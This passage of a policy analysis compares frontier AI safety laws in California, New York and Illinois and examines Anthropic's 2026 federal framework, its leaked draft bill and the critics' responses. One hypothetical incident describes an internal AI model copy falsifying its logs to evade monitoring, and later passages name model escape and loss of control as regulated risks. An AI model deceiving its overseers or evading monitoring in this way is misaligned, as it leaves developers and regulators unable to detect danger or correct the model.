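| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard". The GW Regulatory Studies Center also thinks such a standard is likely, for much the same reason that Brookings gave about SB 53. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, with about 20% of the population.

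A hypothetical incident shows how far states share the standard. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its engineers find signs that a copy used inside the company has falsified its logs to evade monitoring. No test was designed to provoke this, and the behaviour points to materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt. The engineers confirm their suspicion on Friday 10 March.

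This is a critical safety incident in all three states, which share the definition, but the reporting deadlines differ. New York and Illinois count from when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so both reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March, a day before the engineers are certain. California counts from discovery. If the company treats Friday's confirmation as the discovery, its California report is due on 25 March. A cautious company would count from Monday, which makes the report due on 21 March.

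Companies must also send the reports to different agencies: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. New York and Illinois require nearly the same basic facts, so one short description could serve for both. A company that sends it to California at the same time meets all three deadlines and makes the 72-hour limit its national practice.

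If the company does not report the incident to any of the three states, each can seek its own penalty. The penalties for one missed report in each state could total up to $3 million for first violations, or $7 million if the company had already violated all three laws. Only Illinois would then have an auditor checking whether the company responded to the incident as it promised in its framework. The auditor's mandate does not directly cover the duty to report the incident to the state, which is in another section of the Illinois act.

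New York's act also has a narrower scope, so it would not apply if the model were unreleased and the company ran it only in California. The three laws are similar enough for a company to build one safety programme around them, but its lawyers still have to check each state's rules when something goes wrong.

Federal rules would not remove all these differences either. New York copied California's option to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an approved federal standard. In Illinois, following such a standard could count towards compliance with the whole act, but only if the standard also required outside audits at least equivalent to those the state requires.

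### Massachusetts and the bills that went further

The Massachusetts Senate proposal that divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI departed further from the shared text. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information reported that this requirement could set a new standard for AI regulation.

The Massachusetts evaluators would judge whether a model is dangerous, whereas Illinois auditors check whether the company kept its promises. The Massachusetts approach is much closer to what Wisor wanted, and companies would find it harder to protect themselves by making vague promises in their frameworks. But evaluators would have to use more judgment in a field without settled standards, so the trade groups' complaint about subjectivity is stronger here than it was in Illinois. With three evaluations a year,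 evaluators would also have to keep up with new models, and developers would have to give outsiders frequent access to them.

Amodei presented Massachusetts as part of a wider campaign, and his December 2026 post listed stronger state bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Information's report fits his account for Massachusetts, where the proposed evaluations clearly go beyond SB 53. For the other four states, his word is the only evidence. Support for a bill can mean anything from a friendly statement to months of work on the text, and a "stronger" bill could be one that adds a single duty but is otherwise weaker.

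*Regulating the Frontier*, a study published on 22 October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers the enacted frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the five states is among them. Anthropic's campaign for laws stronger than SB 53 had therefore produced one clear success by that autumn, in Illinois. The unsuccessful efforts are some evidence of what the company wanted, but weaker evidence than its support for a law it must obey, because a company that endorses a bill with little chance of passing gains credit without having to comply with it.

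Illinois is better evidence for that reason. Anthropic supported an audit that will apply to Anthropic itself. A year earlier, it had left audits out of its public federal proposal and endorsed SB 53, which didn't include them. Its position moved towards what SB 53's critics wanted in 2025. Amodei also wrote that he would personally argue for strong safeguards in the states and Congress over the coming months.

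By then, Anthropic was treating SB 53 as a minimum, which is in tension with its wish for consistency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies an emerging consensus among state bills on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A state can keep that requirement and add others, as Illinois did. But if Massachusetts adopted its proposal, a developer would need evaluators to assess its models three times a year, in addition to an auditor to check its compliance in Illinois. Each additional state that accepted Anthropic's invitation to build on these laws could add another requirement.

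The two aims can be compatible if companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere. Stronger state laws would then raise safety practice across the country, and differences between them would give Congress a reason to write one national rule. Fernandez's hope that the federal government would build on Illinois's law fits this reading. But it depends on Congress adopting the stronger version. A weak federal ceiling would bring consistency by overriding the Illinois audit requirement, while a federal floor would preserve it and leave other states free to differ.

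## The federal law Anthropic sought in 2026, and the dispute over state powers

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" for AI instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Anthropic had also complained of a patchwork when it endorsed SB 53. On 20 November congressional Republicans tried at the last minute to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In *AI Federalism*, Charlie Bullock (2025) thought the provision might resemble the moratorium the Senate had rejected in July. In December Trump signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as Andy Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

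An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect as scheduled on 1 January. Jung, who writes for the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise.

Anthropic repeated its request for a federal transparency law that month. Amodei did not single out the order in his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技 translated, but he wrote that Anthropic had worked to block the worst attempts at preemption. It had also funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Objecting to the worst attempts left room for preemption that Anthropic could accept, which the company described in June 2026.

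### The Advanced AI Framework

That month Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for governing the most capable models, and Amodei published an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explaining why he had previously settled for transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later.

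He now thought the evidence was available. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He did not cite anything another company had disclosed under SB 53.

Amodei suggested regulating AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

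Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, says the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. They would apply to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Both changes address gaps in SB 53, which can miss efficient models and well-funded laboratories with few customers.

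Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their tests and reports. This is a lighter requirement than the third-party testing in Amodei's essay, because the evaluator would not have to run any tests. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, and repeated violations would bring rising fines tied to worldwide revenue.

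Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Even then, it said, preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety and consumer protection.

So Anthropic had already accepted in June that Congress might override SB 53, if the federal law met the standards in Anthropic's own framework. It did not require the law to match the strictest state law. In his essay, Amodei asks only that companies report incidents "promptly". A federal law with a 15-day deadline might therefore satisfy Anthropic and still override the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

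### The bills already in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities in cyberattack and defence had persuaded her to back the bill.

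TensorFeed reported that the draft would put a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not on state laws about how people use and deploy AI. Frontier safety laws like SB 53 mainly regulate development. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told reporters in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the bill would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

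In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on that draft. According to Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), it would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 while preserving child safety and some other state laws. Anthropic's own draft would do much the same to those three laws. Critics objected more to what Anthropic offered in exchange.

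### How Anthropic's draft would work

Politico published the confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill on 16 October 2026. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

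The process would begin with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found that one of the listed risks was imminent would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To block the model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Commerce would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

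Hashim reported that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new model could help an amateur release a dangerous virus. The evaluator has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Government lawyers then have to argue that the harm is both possible and imminent, and a judge examines the case afresh. If the judge thinks an attack is likely within a year but not soon, the government could lose.

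The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from SB 53, where they define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, so a high threshold means less paperwork. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model, so a high threshold means fewer occasions for doing so. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which SB 53 does not, and leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

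The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. It would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did not find that restriction in the FRONTIER Act.

### The draft against the June condition

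| Matter | Anthropic's June proposals | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified, under standards that governments and industry set | Register with Commerce but certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Government can block or deter dangerous deployments, with safeguards against misuse | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is imminent |
| Later changes | Start lightly if necessary, then adapt as models advance | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
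| State law | Override only with an equally strong federal law | Overrides the main duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |

The draft fails Anthropic's condition most clearly on evaluators. The framework called for qualified evaluators, and Amodei's essay proposed that the government authorise and inspect any private organisation that carried out evaluations. Anthropic's draft would have replaced Illinois's requirement for technical expertise with a requirement to register. Its evaluators would at least have examined the models themselves, which the Illinois auditors would not.

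The draft's fixed rules are another failure. Anthropic had said the framework was needed because AI was advancing quickly, and had suggested that policymakers adapt their approach over time. Under the draft, only Congress could have raised the standard, and states would have lost much of their power to act in the meantime.

The court requirement is harder to judge. Anthropic had always asked for protection against arbitrary or political decisions, and a court is an obvious way to provide it. The draft would also have added a power to block models, which none of the three state laws specifically gives officials. But it would have required the government to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

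Hashim found some provisions better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and praised the rules on company security and the handling of automated AI research and containment failures. These provisions match parts of the June framework, but they do not make up for the weak evaluators, because the government would depend on evaluators to learn that a model was dangerous.

### The critics

Bullock, who works at LawAI, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on fees that depend on results would not prevent this, because a developer could pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one next time. Licensing would give evaluators a reason to fear the regulator as well as the customer.

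Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the draft. He pointed out that it would require a judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thought the draft's limits on state courts and legislatures would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

Anthropic answered that its draft preserved liability under state common law, the rules that judges have developed through past cases. That does not refute Calvin, because a state court could not stop a model beforehand over a catastrophic risk. People injured by the model could still sue for compensation, but preventing harm on this scale matters far more than compensating for it.

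Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Hashim similarly thought a bill offered in the autumn should have been stronger, because the FRONTIER Act dated from July, before a summer of incidents with AI systems and public warnings from employees. He noted that Clark himself believed AI might be able to fully improve itself as early as the following year.

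Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Hashim saw the same motive in Anthropic, which "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Both explanations are speculation, but they fit the draft's insistence on a court. They also give Anthropic a better reason for that insistence than simple self-interest, since a government that can punish a company for political reasons is dangerous in itself.

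In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that officials could abuse a power to block models, especially by threatening to use it. He writes that the government can already take models down in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that hurt relations with allies. He wants a formal power to take a dangerous model down at once, with a quick challenge in court afterwards.

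Both sides therefore want a judge involved, but they disagree about whether the model stays available while the judge decides. Blocking a safe model for a week costs its developer money and deprives its customers of a useful tool, while leaving a model that can help build a biological weapon available for the same week may do irreversible damage. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the worst risks, provided the court rules quickly.

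### Anthropic's first reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within three days of the leak. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. He explained that federal policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as legislation, so Anthropic had shared a legislative version with a small number of congressional offices. That version did not contain everything the company wanted.

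Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a "very strong federal standard". The June framework supports this, but the endorsement of SB 53 contained no such condition.

He still defended common federal rules for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, two of SB 53's main subjects. He made concessions on other subjects, with revised wording that would make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. This change might preserve the Illinois audit, but not necessarily California's reporting rules.

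Cimino said courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking, but one low enough for the government to use the power when it had to. He compared the process to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even there an official can get a temporary order without first notifying the other side.

Cimino added that the draft did not change the government's national security powers or export controls. Stanciuc had reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, so that ban may be narrower than it first appeared. Cimino also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California.

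His most practical point was that a bill without preemption might never pass, because some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not restrain either the states or the federal government. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants. But he objected that circulating one shows legislators what its author would accept, and he thought this draft fell far short of a very strong standard.

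### A floor "rather than a ceiling"

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, which made new AI rules more likely.

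The plan went well beyond the leaked draft. Government agencies or third parties they license would test models, and the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, likened the embedded evaluators to on-site bank examiners. Amodei still wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

He also took a firmer position on the states. In Parekh's account of the essay, federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei repeated the point in his post on X in early December, writing that preemption should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". In June Anthropic had been willing to trade state safety rules for a strong federal law. On a plain reading, his new position is that such a law should usually leave those rules in place.

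In the post, Amodei also gave his fullest explanation of the leaked draft and took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clauses were too broad. In 凤凰网科技's translation, he said he had not read the draft himself because it was not a serious push to pass a law. For a serious bill, as with SB 1047, he said he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to legislators in Washington.

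He said congressional offices had asked for the text, and he had told his staff to go ahead to show that Anthropic meant what it had proposed in public. He said he had not intended it even as the opening of a negotiation. The spokesperson's October statement is hard to reconcile with this account, since it presented the draft as something Congress should act on. The draft may have contradicted the June framework because it was written in a hurry and the chief executive never read it, but that is a poor excuse for sending it to the people who write federal law.

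Amodei continued to defend court review. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases may never develop a rigorous process and may approve models too easily, and that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge may be stricter in practice. This is a reasonable argument for outside review, but he gave no example of it in the post. It also doesn't address Calvin's objection, because a court can review an agency's reasons and still consider the harm a dangerous model might do.

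In October Cimino had promised new preemption wording, but by December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft any more legislation. He thought an informal framework might work better, since members of Congress could take ideas from it for their own bills. He said Anthropic would support state and federal bills or try to amend them, depending on how well they matched his principles.

The FRONTIER Act would be a hard test of that promise. It overrides the same three state laws as Anthropic's draft, so a company that wants a federal floor should ask Obernolte and Trahan to let states keep stricter rules. The bill could then lose the support of the members Cimino described, who want limits on state regulation in return for their votes.
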